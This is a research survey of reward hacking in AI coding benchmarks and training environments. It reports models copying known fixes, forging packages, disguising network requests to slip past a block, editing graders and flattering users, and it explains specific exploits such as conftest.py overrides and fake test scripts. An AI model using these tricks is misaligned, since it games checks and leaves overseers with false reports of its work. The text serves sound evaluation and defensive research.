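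In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one specific solution. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a value holds). The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that were not in the task description. For example, one human repair had resolved three issues with a mathematical function, but the task described only one of them.

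About 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified, are faulty. A model that solved all the remaining tasks would score 83.6%, not far above the record at the time. But some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its reasoning showed that it remembered a new setting from Django's release notes. The tests required that setting, although the issue did not clearly ask for it.

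Models can memorise benchmark answers because developers train them on public code. Gemini 3 Flash recited the repair for the username task when given only the task's ID number. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the repair or exact wording for some tasks. Faulty tests therefore favoured models that had memorised the answers, since a model could hardly guess the required names. Cleaning the git records does not prevent this memorisation. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

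### The same leak in SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro from larger changes to 11 actively maintained projects in Python and several other languages. People wrote more detailed requirements for its 731 public tasks. In 2025, users found that its environments also contained later versions of the code, and the problem was reported again in 2026.

Several groups patched their own copies of the benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a set-up that isolates the repository history and blocks GitHub, and warns that the official environments might still have the leak. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model developer Poolside, found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used, including Verified and Pro, were open to history leaks or web searches. Poolside removed the history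 leaks and sent its corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers.

Jain measured how much copying affected scores on Pro. An AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. The model had found the answer on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the git history in 9%. Jain then hid the git history and allowed downloads only from approved package sources. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

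These figures also suggest that Opus 4.8 could have solved most of the copied tasks without help. It retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when the web was blocked. This suggests it needed the fix in roughly a quarter of the copied tasks. The estimate is rough because it compares separate attempts and because blocking the web may also hinder legitimate work.

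In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers had found 249. Most of the faults were like those in Verified, with tests that were too strict or that checked things the instructions left out. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models were evidently passing some of the broken tasks. Some of these were easier to pass because their tests checked too little of the requested feature.

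### Repairs in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes several rounds of checks. In the last round, AI agents compared each task's instructions with its tests and looked for correct work among attempts that had failed the tests. The agents flagged 200 tasks, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours examining the flags, about two hours per task.

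If the instructions omitted something the tests required, the engineers added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then tried to solve the task from the new text. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. If the tests were at fault, the engineers usually discarded the task, because writing a new test would have changed what the task measured.

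All the rounds together changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Too high |
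| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The faults in the first three rows can make correct work fail, and they account for 403 of the 480 tasks, or 84%. Only 56 tasks were too easy to pass. Most of the work on V2 therefore went into making the benchmark fairer to the models rather than harder to exploit. One task involved listing the applications on a Mac, and its tests expected the name "Sample" where the instructions implied "Sample.app". No system had passed it before the engineers clarified the instructions, but all five that tried it afterwards passed.

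Dan and colleagues dealt with the exploits by changing the environment for every task. They removed later versions from the git records, and they closed the network after a frontier model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, so it could evidently solve about two thirds of them without copying. The other 114 had raised its score by almost 16 percentage points.

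Some of the 114 may have failed by chance, since models don't solve exactly the same tasks every time. A separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, gives an idea of how many. When its developers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 failures became passes. If chance were the main cause of these changes, the two numbers should have been much closer.

In V2, an agent can connect only to the server that runs its AI model. In one attempt, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to that server, and the system blocked it. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 had contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts, far fewer than Jain found for Opus 4.8. The difference doesn't show that Opus 5 is more honest, because the tests used different set-ups and Jain found that even the wording of the prompt affects how often models cheat.

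### Forged packages and the clean container

Closing the network led some agents to a different exploit. Most programs depend on packages of other people's code, which programmers normally download. Some agents that could not download a package made a fake one or altered the copies already on the machine. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, also forged a package version.

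The fakes worked because the original grader ran on the same virtual machine the agent had just used. A real user would have received only the agent's changes to the project, without the forged package, and the program would have failed. Dan and colleagues used a scripted agent that changed none of the project's code. It received full credit by replacing the program that runs Python with a script that printed the word "PASSED".

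V2 now saves the agent's changes to the project, applies them in a fresh container (a new copy of the environment), and runs the tests there. All the forged packages that had passed on the agent's machine failed in the fresh container.

| Structural patch | Exploit it ends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the test files before grading | Editing the tests | Altering other software that the grader uses |
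| Remove later versions from the git records | Reading the repair in the project's history | Finding it on the web |
| Close the network | Downloading the repair | Remembering it from training |
| Grade in a fresh container | Altering anything outside the submitted fix | Forgeries inside the fix |

CAISI's records support the first row. Several models edited the tests on Verified, but the edits never helped them because the grader restored the files before running the tests. Pro's instructions to agents included a request not to edit tests, which V2 replaced with an automatic reset. An agent can still put a fake version of a missing package inside its fix, so Dan and colleagues added a detector that searches fixes for signs of forgery.

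At least four rounds from 2025 to October 2026 meet the counting rule. They involved the leaked history on SWE-bench, the same leak on SWE-bench Pro, downloads from GitHub, and changes outside the submitted fix. The total excludes private patches by groups such as Cursor. It also excludes all repairs to faulty tests, because a test that rejects correct work is not an exploit.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the V2 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. The best systems now differ by only a handful of tasks, so the developers also report results on 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

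### An attack on the repaired tasks

None of these patches stops a model from writing code that works only for the cases in the hidden tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked 100 of V2's 642 tasks for such weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had one attempt at exploiting each task with only the information an agent normally gets, and one with the tests in view.

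Rajan confirmed exploits in 23 of the 100 tasks, with 30 false fixes in all. One false fix was supposed to rewrite search queries, but it only looked up the answers in a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to add a security option for blocking untrusted input, but it blocked only the two inputs used in the tests.

A false fix counted as confirmed only if it passed the original tests and failed an additional one that the reference fix passed. Rajan ran the additional tests in the task's own environment, whereas automated audits such as BenchJack and Zhong and colleagues' hacker-fixer loops rely on AI judges or people for confirmation. Rajan's standard is fairly strict, but AI models still decided whether a fix was wrong, and nobody checked their decisions by hand. An additional test could also fail a fix for lacking a detail that the instructions don't require, as many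 of the original tests did.

The true number could, however, be well above 23. In another 35 tasks a suspicious fix passed, but the checks did not show whether it was wrong. A better attacker might also find more. On 49 tasks from the older Verified set, Rajan counted any passing fix that behaved differently from the reference. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of these tasks and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 or 29, depending on the run. Both models had seen part of the reference fix. When Rajan withheld that part from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the supposed exploits turned out to be correct repairs.

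The same attack on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests agents on command-line work, succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks, and both times the attacker needed to see the grading code. One task asked the agent to decipher a hidden text made up of sentences the agent could already read elsewhere. The other asked for a mathematical proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and the attacker turned off part of the checking. Rajan also asked the attacker to target the grading system itself, but only the Lean trick worked.

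Rajan wrote an additional test or a correction to the grader for each of the 25 tasks. Such repairs can easily reject correct fixes too. In an earlier experiment, AI models wrote tests to block known exploits on SWE-bench Verified, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result also rejected the reference fix. An AI judge had approved some of these faulty tests. Running each new test on the reference fix catches this mistake, although the test may still reject a different correct solution.

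### Wrong fixes on leaderboards and in training data

Rajan's attacker was trying to cheat, so its success rate shows what the tests allow rather than what models normally do. On DeepSWE, a similar benchmark, the attacker found exploits in 9 of the 112 tasks (8%). For comparison, Rajan examined 1,344 passing fixes by five of the highest-scoring models on the benchmark's public leaderboard and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. That is a minimum, because Rajan counted a fix as wrong only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and three AI reviews judged it wrong.

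METR (2026) asked software maintainers to review AI-written fixes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, mixed with the original human fixes, and found that many of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. A maintainer may reject a working fix because it is badly written, so these results don't mean that the models were cheating.

Wrong fixes can also end up in training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 records of agents at work, each kept because the agent's fix passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the fixes that differed from the reference. AI reviewers judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong, and other reviews of the same cases produced rates between 6.4% and 10.5%. In a newer collection from NVIDIA, the figure was 9 out of 384 (2.3%).

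Rajan did not test whether these examples made the trained models more likely to cheat, but some of the examples certainly showed cheating. In one, the agent's code recognised the tests' random numbers and returned the expected answers from a table.

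## Experiments that run the patch-and-exploit cycle automatically

The round counts in the earlier cases are minimums. In 2026 several research teams ran the cycle themselves, using AI models to both attack and patch. This let the teams record every round and test each patched version with fresh attacks.

Two of these studies come from largely the same team. Zhong and colleagues published the first in June, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presented an improved version in October.

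### Two counts from one audit

Both papers describe an audit of five collections of command-line tasks for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tried to pass each task without doing the work or seeing the verifier. An AI judge reviewed the 4,848 attempts that passed and classed about three quarters as exploits. The researchers checked 49 of the affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

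The June paper reports exploits in 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%), and the October paper in 409 of 1,860 (22%). The whole difference is in the Terminal-Bench family, where the number of exploitable tasks rises from 85 to 171. Both papers report 238 exploitable tasks in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. New attacks can't explain the increase, because both papers report the same 3,632 successful exploits.

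The difference between the two papers' counts matters most for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they report 13 and 47 exploitable tasks out of 89. Neither paper explains the difference, but the researchers may have changed how they merged duplicates, since some tasks appear in more than one Terminal-Bench collection.

### Attack, patch and check

The hacker-fixer loop of Zhong and colleagues starts with an honest attempt at the unpatched task. If a solver can't pass in four tries, the researchers leave the task out, because they couldn't tell whether a patch had broken it.

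An attacking model then tries to earn full credit without doing the task. It has three attempts, and after each failure it gets a summary of what went wrong. If an attempt succeeds, a second model, the fixer, reads the record of the attempt and either edits the verifier to block the exploit or, if it judges the attempt to be honest work, leaves the verifier alone.

Finally, a solver does the task honestly, and the patched verifier checks the solution. The loop keeps the patch only if the solution passes. Otherwise it discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure. The cycle ends when the attacker fails three times in a row or uses up its iterations, normally ten.

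Two additions helped the loop find more exploits. The attacker could read the verifier's code for most of the run, and fixers on different tasks could share general patches. When new shared patches were available, the loop usually used an iteration to import them into a task instead of attacking it, so not every iteration was a full round.

Gemini 3 Flash attacked and patched the verifiers, and the researchers tested the patched verifiers with two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. This setup imitates the situation of a developer who has to protect a verifier today against next year's models.

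### KernelBench by iteration

The main run covered 100 KernelBench tasks, which all use the same verifier code. The researchers tested the patched verifier on one of these tasks. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of 15 published exploits, and it wrote 133 attacks. An attack succeeded if the verifier accepted the output and reported a speed-up of at least 12.

The table shows the share of these attacks that succeeded and the share of Gemini's honest programs that passed. "Raw" patches are the loop's own output, and "relaxed" patches are those patches after a later correction.

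| Iteration | Attacks, raw | Honest programs, raw | Attacks, relaxed | Honest programs, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 62% | 98% | 62% | 98% |
| 2 | Not reported | Not reported | 17% | 98% |
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 41% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 94% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 (last) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The raw patches stopped the exploits, but they also made the verifier reject every honest program at iterations 5, 8 and 13. The honest check missed this because, to save time, Zhong and colleagues had run it on each task's reference program instead of asking a model to write a new solution. The reference program never calls load_inline, the standard PyTorch function for adding custom GPU code, although the task instructions show solutions that use it. One patch disabled Python's tools for inspecting running code, which load_inline needs. The reference program still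 passed, so the loop kept the patch.

At iteration 11, the fixer tested some imported patches on a program that used load_inline. The program failed, so the fixer narrowed the patch responsible. Most of Gemini's honest programs then passed, but only 22% of Opus's did. Over the next two iterations, the fixer undid this correction by copying the broad version of the patch back from other tasks.

After the run, the researchers showed the fixer an honest program that failed and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two patches, and the verifier again accepted 98% of Gemini's honest programs and 92% of Opus's. From iteration 8 onward, the edit let none of the test attacks back in. At iteration 5, however, it raised the attacks' success rate from 5% to 41%, presumably because the verifier still depended on the checks that the edit removed.

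The 0% result, from 133 attempts, is consistent with a true success rate of about 2%, and the attempts were variations on only 15 ideas. The researchers also wrote the attack programs once and ran them unchanged against every version of the verifier. They argue that an attacker who can't see the verifier or learn whether an attack worked would have written the same programs anyway, but a model in training does learn whether an attack worked.

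The loop closed the published exploits, but its own attacker was still finding new ones when the run ended after 14 iterations.

### When a weak attacker gives up

A loop can also stop too early, as the simplest version did at iteration 2. Zhong and colleagues compared it with three other versions.

| Attacker could read the verifier | Tasks shared patches | Loop stopped | Known exploits that still worked | Opus 4.7 attacks without hints |
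|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Iteration 2 | 52% | 61% |
| No | Yes | Iteration 5 | 6% | 6% |
| Yes | No | Iteration 8 | 2% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | Still finding exploits at the end | 0% | 0% |

The versions of the loop that stopped later left fewer exploits open. In the simplest version, the patches cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate when attacking without hints from 76% to 20% but did not change Opus's. The loop's attacker was also a Gemini model, so it may have exposed mainly the exploits that Gemini models tend to use.

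Shared patches also worked well on KernelBench because every task has the same verifier. All the patches in the tested task's final verifier came from 13 other tasks.

### Isolation before patching

The June loop did less well on Terminal-Bench, where the tasks vary much more. Across 77 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but its success with eight exploits devised by people fell only from 50% to 39%. The share of honest solutions that the verifiers accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, an agent had to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The test also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

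The most successful of the eight exploits left a program running in the background. When the test script appeared, the program replaced it with one that awarded full marks. Patching reduced the exploit's success rate only from 87% to 73%, because the tests ran on the machine the agent had just controlled.

Some patches may have helped attackers. When the loop's attacker couldn't read the verifier, the success rate of the eight exploits rose from 43% to 51%, counting only attempts that an AI judge confirmed as exploits. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches had added scripts to the verifier that the exploits could also hijack.

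For the October study, Zeng and colleagues therefore moved the grading to a separate machine before the loop began. Their software runs the reference solution once and draws up a list of expected outputs from the files that the solution changes. As in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the tests then run in a fresh container, which receives only the files on that list. The fixer can edit the tests and shorten the list.

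GPT-5.6-Luna ran the new loop for up to 15 iterations on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked the results. The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rates, with three attempts per task in each column. An attack counted only if GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, classified it as an exploit. The last two rows show results for a single repair instead of repeated ones.

| Version | No hints | Known exploits described | Verifier's code available | Honest attempts that passed |
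|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated, no patches | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After iteration 2 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After iteration 5 | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After iteration 10 | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After iteration 15 | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| One repair, checked | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, unchecked | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |

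Isolation alone, a single structural patch, more than halved the success rate of attacks without hints. It was also more effective than 15 iterations of repairs. After the full loop ran without isolation, unhinted attacks still succeeded 33.3% of the time, and attacks based on known exploits succeeded 82.0% of the time.

The success rate of unhinted attacks hardly declined after iteration 5. It went from 13.1% to 12.7% and then 12.1%, changes too small to distinguish from chance with 306 attempts per version. The rate seems to have leveled off, at least against this attacker.

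Attackers who could read the verifier succeeded much more often, but their success rate kept falling, by about 0.8 percentage points per iteration over the last five iterations. At that pace, it would take roughly 80 more iterations to reach zero, and the decline might not continue. After the final iteration, Opus 5 could still exploit 71.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts.

The relevant rate depends on how secret the verifier is. Many benchmarks publish their grading code, so the 63.1% rate is more relevant to them. A developer can hide the verifier from a model during training, but the model may make far more than three attempts and learns from the reward each time.

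The 102 tasks were also limited to ones Luna could both solve and exploit, so the rates don't measure how common exploits are in Terminal-Bench as a whole.

### One repair or many

For the single repair, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated task and gave them all to the fixer at once. With the usual checks on honest solutions, this repair cut the success rate of attackers who could read the verifier from 96.1% to 83.3%. The loop had already done better by its second iteration. But the loop cost about six times as much in total, $1.45 per task compared with $0.24, so extra computing may explain part of its advantage.

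A task based on a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, shows how repeated attacks helped. The isolated version still copied the agent's whole project folder to the grader, so an agent could replace the real tests with fake ones. The fixer limited the copying to the one file that needed fixing and wrote new tests. The attacker then disabled the function the tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote that too, and the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests themselves. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, and each led to another patch.

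The single repair also introduced new tests but kept the comparison function that the attacker could disable. This weakness became useful only after the fake tests stopped working, so attacks on the unpatched version had not revealed it. Opus 5 succeeded in all three attempts against the single repair and in none against the loop's final version.

The October loop also protected honest solutions better. One model reviewed each patch to see whether it had changed what the task required, the loop replayed honest solutions saved from earlier attempts, and a solver wrote a new solution without seeing the tests. When the researchers removed all three checks, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, and most of that drop had occurred by iteration 2. Without the checks, the success rate of attackers who could read the verifier also fell slightly, from 63.1% to 57.5%.

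Saved solutions alone did not catch every bad patch. In one task, an agent had to build an image classifier that runs from the command line. All 11 saved solutions still passed after a patch, but the new solver's program needed a file that the patch had removed from the list of outputs. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer put the file back on the list and kept its other changes.

### Another false stop on KernelBench

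Zeng and colleagues also ran their loop on 53 KernelBench tasks. Submissions to these tasks have to run during grading, so copying them to a clean machine doesn't make them safe. Their isolation therefore included an outside program that measured time spent on the GPU.

One task asked for a faster way to calculate averages. The loop found and patched five exploits:

| Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|
| Replace the saved correct answers with zeros, then return zeros | Copy only the solution file to the grader |
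| Read the saved correct answers | Run the submission before the reference program creates them |
| Alter the reference program | Keep it in a protected location |
| Calculate correctly during the checks but return zeros while the timer runs | Check the output of every timed run |
| Calculate once, then return the saved result | Use new inputs for every run |

The attacker then failed three times, and the loop marked the task as robust. Opus 5 later found a sixth exploit that ran the calculation on the main processor and gave the GPU only tiny jobs, so the GPU-only timer recorded almost no time.

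Across the 53 tasks, Opus 5 succeeded against the final verifiers in 81.1% of attempts when it could read their code and in none when it could not. The June study's 0% on KernelBench also came from attackers who could not read the verifier, so it doesn't show that no exploits remained.

### Flaws that patches could not reach

A month before the first of these studies, Wang, Li and colleagues had tried automatic patching on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026). Their system, BenchJack, uses an AI coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and build an exploit. The exploit must go through the official grading process and may use only what an ordinary agent could see and do. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a task.

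A second coding agent then patched each benchmark. Almost every original exploit stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. An operator who retested only the original exploits would have concluded that nearly all the patches worked.

Wang and colleagues continued the cycle for three rounds on the benchmarks that had held up best.

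| Benchmark | What agents do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Use websites | 0% exploitable within three rounds |
| OSWorld | Use a desktop computer | 0% exploitable within three rounds |
| AgentBench | Various tasks | Under 10% after three rounds |
| SWE-bench Pro | Repair software | Under 10% after three rounds |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | Still widely exploitable after one patch |
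| Terminal-Bench | Use the command line | Still widely exploitable after one patch |

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent could add a nine-line file called conftest.py to its fix. Pytest, which runs the tests, automatically loads any file with that name, and this one changed every result to a pass. The benchmark restored its own test files before grading but left the agent's new files in place. Terminal-Bench had a similar weakness because the grader ran on the agent's machine and relied on the programs there.

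Patching the grading code couldn't solve this problem while the agent could still control what that code relied on. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "design choices to be undone". Moving the grading to a clean machine removes much of the problem, but conftest.py is part of the submitted fix, so the grader would also have to restrict which files it accepts.

The researchers picked the four better benchmarks because they had responded well to the first patch, so the results are weak evidence about an average benchmark. AgentBench also started with a much smaller share of exploitable tasks than the rest (300 of 903). The 0% figures mean that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, a sign that proved misleading in the weaker hacker-fixer loops. The repair process, as described, also doesn't check that honest solutions still pass, so some of the improvement could have come from verifiers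 that reject honest solutions too.

### A hundred iterations of written rules

The attackers in these loops learned between attempts only by reading notes on earlier ones. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker while the patches accumulated. Their test, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated sets of regulations. To build 32 of them, the researchers took real rules, such as those on airline tickets or drug patents, and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes.

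The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sees the rules, the patches so far and a list of what earns points. It doesn't see an instruction to look for loopholes. It writes six plans in each iteration, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates what each plan would lead to and gives it an outcome score. The reward for a plan is

R = e + q

where e is 0 if the plan breaks a patch or makes no sense, 0.5 if it is valid but doesn't beat the best outcome score so far, and 1 if it does. The value of q ranks the valid plans in the group from 0 to 1. A plan with e = 0 gets no reward at all.

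Suppose two of the six plans break a patch and one of the other four sets a new record. If the ranks are evenly spaced, the rewards are 2, 1.17, 0.83, 0.5, 0 and 0, which average 0.75. Training strengthens plans that earn more than the average, so here it would strengthen the top three, including two that obeyed the patches and scored fairly well without setting a record.

After each iteration, Gemini adds a rule to the list against each successful loophole, while the scoring stays the same. Each rule is a detector patch written as a sentence, and an AI model decides whether a plan breaks it.

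Most runs lasted ten iterations, but Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100.

| Rules | Different loopholes found | Patches added | Iteration with the best score | Plans that passed in the last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
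| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The total number of loopholes kept rising through all 100 iterations, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the cycle does not settle. Many patches banned a particular way of earning points but left the underlying loophole open, so later plans could reuse the same trick in more compliant language.

The table also contains evidence that the patches worked. The best score came in the first half of every run, and within the first 13 iterations in three of them, so later loopholes were worth less. If the long runs also used six plans per iteration, only one of the 30 plans passed in the final iteration. But SocioHack has no equivalent of the honest solver, so it is unclear whether the growing list of rules was blocking loopholes or had become so restrictive that hardly any plan could pass.

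Larger penalties did not solve the problem either. When the researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones.

Training seemed to help the model find loopholes in the real rules. In the ordinary ten-iteration runs, its plans matched 61% of the amendments the researchers had removed, compared with 43% for an untrained copy that saw its own growing list of patches. These loopholes are public, so the model may have already read about some of them. In 20 invented settings with planted loopholes, the trained model found 52% of the loopholes, while the untrained model found 61% when simply asked for 60 plans.

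Gemini 3 Flash simulated the outcomes, wrote the patches and judged whether a plan matched a real loophole, so its mistakes could affect every stage. Liu and colleagues had people check some of this work. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 matches. People accepted 90% of the simulator's readings of what a plan would do, but when the simulator had recorded at least one action, both reviewers accepted its reading only 74% of the time.

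The judge could also match plans to amendments too loosely. It matched one airline plan, a single paragraph of advice on finding cheap fares, to nine of the ten amendments in that setting.

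## Patches to reward models and training environments at AI labs

The model that exploited SocioHack's simulated regulations never reached the public. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also use reinforcement learning (RL) to train models that millions of people rely on. They rarely publish dated lists of their patches, so much of the evidence on how well patches work comes from experiments on small open models.

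### Long and flattering answers

A reward model learns from comparisons. People, or a larger model standing in for them, see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model's scores until they predict these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%.

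The formula doesn't include why people preferred an answer, so a reward model can learn to favour length, as in the earlier example of long, informative answers, or agreement with the user. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes overoptimisation, in which training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but the answers improve by human standards only for a while and then often get worse.

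*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured three such exploits by recording the length of a model's summaries, how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, and how often it gamed programming tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into its code. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

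| Training | Summary length (tokens) | Gave in to the user | Gamed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 142 | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Plain RL | 341 | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| RL with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 261 | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| RL with a length correction | 192 | 48.4% | 38.2% |
| RL with a retrained reward model | 184 | 43.1% | 32.3% |

Plain RL made the summaries 2.4 times as long but raised their score on a standard measure of overlap with the reference summaries only from 22.8 to 24.1. The length correction, ODIN, gives the reward model one output that tracks length and another that tracks everything else, and RL uses only the second. ODIN removed about three quarters of the extra length, and the overlap score was slightly higher than under plain RL.

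For the last row, the researchers retrained the reward model once, using exploits that an attacking model had found. This worked better than the length correction against all three exploits, but all three remained more common than before RL. In the flattery test, each of the three remedies also lowered the model's helpfulness score by 9 to 12 points compared with plain RL.

### Four rounds of retraining

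A model changes during training, so it soon writes answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model and running RL again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether repeating this process ends overoptimisation or just postpones it.

A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its preferences served as the target. This let the researchers measure the target directly throughout training, which a real developer cannot do. The model in training had 410 million parameters, and the reward models that learned to imitate the gold model had 70 or 160 million.

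In each round, the current model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on the choices and then ran 6,000 steps of RL against it. They did this for four rounds and repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's narrowed from round to round. In the first round, a model that drifted far enough from its starting point got a negative gold score. By the fourth, models that drifted just as far still got positive gold scores, provided each round had restarted from the original model. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every design Wolf and colleagues tried.

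Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, instead of only the latest ones, gave the best results, although each reward model then took more compute to train than the last. Restarting from the original model each round was also safer than continuing from the latest one. A model that was carried over kept what it had learned from the earlier, faulty reward, even after the reward was repaired. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

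The rate of exploitation converged to a low level, at least over four rounds. The three-round figure may not carry over to large models. The gold model was also an easier target than people, because its preferences never changed.

### An auditor for the reward model

Beigi and colleagues propose leaving the reward model unchanged and adding a detector. In the first stage, a model called the Hacker learns to find answers that the reward model overrates. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to distinguish these answers from good ones using the reward model's internal activity. The two keep adapting to each other, and the Auditor also trains on older exploits so that it still detects them.

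In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and use it to reduce suspicious rewards in ordinary RL:

reward used in training = R × A^γ

R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the reduction is. The researchers tried this on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a typical genuine answer gets a reward of 0.91 × 0.89², or 0.72, and a typical exploit gets 0.89 × 0.21², or 0.04.

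With this method, Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries averaging 157 tokens, gave in to the user 36.4% of the time, and gamed 18.4% of the programming tasks. Its summary length and rate of giving in were close to their levels before RL, but it still gamed tasks almost five times as often as it had before. Its helpfulness score was less than one point below the score with plain RL.

The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers, depending on the task and the kind of error. Raising γ past its best value kept reducing the exploits but also began to suppress good answers. Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the Auditor is safe because ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. They compared the Auditor with a reward model they had retrained only once, so it is unclear how it would compare with one retrained several times, as in Wolf and colleagues' work.

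### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the cause a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

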